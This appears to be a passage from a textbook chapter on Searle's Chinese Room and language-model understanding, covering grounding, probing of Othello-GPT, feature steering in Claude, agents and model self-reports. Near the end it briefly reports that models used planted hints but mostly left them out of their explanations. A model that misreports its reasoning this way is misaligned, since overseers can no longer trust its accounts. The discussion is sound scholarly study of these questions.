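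Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but denies that Coelho Mollo and Millière have shown that models have it. He thinks organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with this connection but can't create it. A hungry child reaching for a hamburger would have this connection, unlike a model trained on menus. This explains why the bird, which the butterfly made sick, is a more convincing example than the model. But it is not obvious why a state has to matter to somebody before it can be about something.

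Choi claims to refute Searle's premise about syntax wherever we can specify which answers are correct. Someone outside the room could ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. A finite rulebook can't list all the answers, so it must contain a general method. Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if a fixed, finite mechanism gives correct answers to an unlimited range of questions, and that meaning in such a subject is just the arrangement of functions that produces those answers. Searle wouldn't accept this definition, because the operator could multiply Chinese numerals correctly without discovering that they were numerals. Still, researchers can now look inside a trained model to see whether it uses a general method or a list of answers.

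### Reading and altering internal states

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, bring together studies of the computations inside models. They start from the idea that understanding consists in grasping connections. They argue there is evidence that models can connect different descriptions of one thing, connect things into facts, and find a principle behind many facts.

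Some of the clearest evidence comes from a study of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". It never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to give legal moves very reliably. The researchers also removed every game with a particular opening from its training data, about a quarter of the possible games. The model still gave legal moves after that opening, so it wasn't just repeating memorised games.

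The researchers used *probes* to find out whether the model kept track of the board. As a model processes a game, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. The researchers recorded these for many games, together with the true state of each square. They then trained a separate, much smaller program, the probe, to work out from the activations alone whether a square was empty, black or white, and tested it on new games. The simplest type is a *linear* probe, which computes

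score = **w** · **x** + *b*

Here **x** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of learned numbers, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by the matching number in **w**, then adds up the results and *b* to get a score. A positive score means that the feature is present.

Li's linear probes made many mistakes. More complicated probes brought the error rate down to 1.7 percent, but a complicated probe might be computing the board state itself instead of finding it in the model. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and these were almost perfect. The model represented the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it was.

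Even so, a model might contain information it never uses, so both teams tested for this by altering the activations. Li's team changed a disc from black to white in the model's internal record while leaving the list of moves unchanged. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. This is good evidence that the record guides its predictions.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues did a similar experiment on a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a second network to represent the model's activations as combinations of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest values only when the bridge appeared in the input. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum,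 Claude kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. Asked about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Researchers still disagree about how reliably this method finds the features that a model really uses, but this result would be hard to explain if the feature had nothing to do with the bridge.

Nanda and colleagues found that a tiny model had replaced memorised answers with a method. They trained it to add numbers that start again from 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so that 55 + 71 is 13. At first the model got the sums in its training data right and new sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the same data, it got nearly all the new sums right as well. It had come to treat numbers as angles. To add 55 and 71, it in effect moved 55 steps around a circle of 113 steps and then another 71, landing on 13. It did this on several circles,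 with steps of a different size on each, and combined the results to pick out the exact answer. The researchers disabled the parts that did this to see how well the model did from memory, and then disabled everything else to test the method on its own.

### General methods and shortcuts

These examples are unusually tidy. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which general methods work alongside memorised text and crude shortcuts. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough. Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the final digits.

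van Duijn and colleagues report some less flattering results. Researchers trained models on taxi journeys in Manhattan until they could predict the next turn almost perfectly. The models did badly when the researchers introduced unlikely but valid detours, and the street map implied by their predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent of the time when it was an unlikely one. Newer reasoning models do much better, although likely answers still help them. We would not expect such a large gap in a person who had understood the code.

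So the same model can rely on an accurate internal record for one task and a shortcut for another, and we can't tell from good answers alone which it used. A single verdict on whether the model understands may therefore be too crude, even for those who think a suitable internal structure is enough for understanding.

### What the operator's scratch paper would contain

If the operator ran Othello-GPT by hand, he would never know that he was playing a game, but his scratch paper would contain a record of the whole board. Someone with the right probe could read that record, and if they changed the right numbers without his knowledge, he would hand out different moves.

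Searle complained in 1982 that no defender of the systems reply had even begun to show how a system could attach meaning to its symbols. The Othello experiments at least begin to do this, by showing that the model has an internal state that changes with the position of the discs and affects its next move. They are also evidence against the idea that a language model can only combine words that often occur together.

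However, Searle could accept all these results, since no pattern of activations could force him to change his mind. The operator handles the numbers that record the board without knowing what they stand for, and Searle denied understanding even to a program that simulated every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. As with Leibniz's mill, though, he can't treat a failure to see understanding among the parts as evidence for his view.

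Beckmann and Queloz can treat the results as evidence of understanding because they define understanding as a grasp of connections, and the results show that a model contains and uses such connections. Someone who thinks that grasping a connection involves being aware of it will say that the results don't address what Searle was asking about.

### Changing a model's relations to the world

If humans understand because their causal relations to the world can change, it matters how far a language model's relations can change too. That depends on what the model is connected to and whether it is still being trained.

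An ordinary chat doesn't change a model's weights. If a customer corrects the model about dumplings, it may make the same mistake with the next customer, like the robot with the fixed rulebook. But Henry Molaison could hardly form new memories either, and he still understood English. Fixed weights alone therefore don't put a model in the operator's position. Whether training gave the model enough contact with the world matters more.

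A text-only model's contact with the world comes entirely through what people have written. Someone blind from birth can learn a lot about colour from what sighted people say, but she can also relate it to what she hears and touches. The model has no such experience to draw on, which may matter in a case that Keller and Eisenmann discuss. In a standard psychological test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 could pass tests of this kind, but it often failed when the bag was transparent and the character could see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues concluded in a 2025 study that many such errors arise because the models fail to infer that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. Stating this in the prompt corrected many of the errors.

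Information in the prompt can change what a model does without changing its weights, and can make up for gaps in its training. Models that had learned the name of a celebrity's parent often couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent, but they had no difficulty when the relevant facts were in the prompt. The effect lasts only while the model has that text. For the operator, it would be like getting an extra sheet of paper and having to give it back later.

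Further training makes a lasting change to the weights. If human raters mark down false answers about dumplings, the model becomes less likely to give them. This is the kind of learning that Kugel thought the room left out. A person learns just by going about her life, whereas a model's developers usually decide when to train it and on what.

An *agent* is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, such as running code or searching the web. van Duijn and colleagues mention an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it. The word "delete" is now connected to something the agent did and to the result. This may be the best case for saying that a model without a camera or body knows what a word refers to, because a file is made of symbols in a computer, and the agent can inspect it about as directly as we can. Deleting files doesn't help the model know what "dumpling" refers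 to, though. The results of using tools also mostly reach the model as more text in its prompt, and affect its weights only if developers use them for training. According to the textbook, no known study has tested whether using tools changes a model's representations.

Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in a later blog post that language models now more often handle images as well as text. The model turns a picture into tokens and processes them with the words, so a photograph can connect it to a bridge, as well as somebody's description. Harnad's point that the operator can't do a camera's job applies here too. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that image input is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Image input doesn't guarantee competence either. In 2023, models that combined vision and language had trouble with relations as simple as "left of" and "under", and a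 2026 study found that many such problems remained.

A robot body would also let the model decide what to look at and find out what happens when it cuts a dumpling open. If it kept training on the results, it would have causal connections to dumplings, and it could revise those connections and act on the dumplings. Anyone who thought that humans differ from computers only because humans have these things would have to give up the distinction. Cojocariu could still object that nothing matters to the robot, and Searle could put the operator inside it, as he did with the robot proposed at Yale.

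### Asking the model

Searle's evidence that the operator didn't understand Chinese was that he would honestly say so. We trust the operator because we already know that he has a mind and can normally tell when he doesn't follow a conversation. We are still trying to find out whether the same is true of a language model, so there is reason to treat its claim to understand Chinese differently.

A model's training text is full of people saying that they understand things, or that they don't, so the model can produce either statement whether or not it understands. Fine-tuning can make one of them more likely. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a chatbot plays a character, and the same model can play one that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. Cole's operator similarly gave answers for both the person in Chengdu and the person in Busan. Researchers also made Claude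 say that it was the Golden Gate Bridge by amplifying one of its internal features. A model's denial that it understands is therefore no better evidence than its claim that it does.

Some experiments suggest that models have limited access to their own states. In 2025, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, and it predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Jack Lindsey added a pattern associated with writing in capital letters to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials, it reported something like an intense, loud concept.

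Other results give reason to doubt models' explanations of their own behaviour. A model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched the probabilities it assigned to them no better than they matched other models' probabilities. When researchers planted hints about the right answer in a question, models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written explanations. People also give confident but mistaken reasons for their choices, so these results don't show that models have no minds.

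Our own impressions aren't much more reliable. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare the impression that a fluent chatbot has a mind to seeing a face in the clouds. They think people may keep responding to it as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer.

Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed in 2023 that developers could train models to report accurately on internal states that researchers can check. Such training might make us more willing to believe a model that says it is uncertain or has noticed a change in its activations. But to check its answer to "Do you understand Chinese?", we would have to agree on which internal states count as understanding. Searle thought that no state counts just because of the role it plays in a program.
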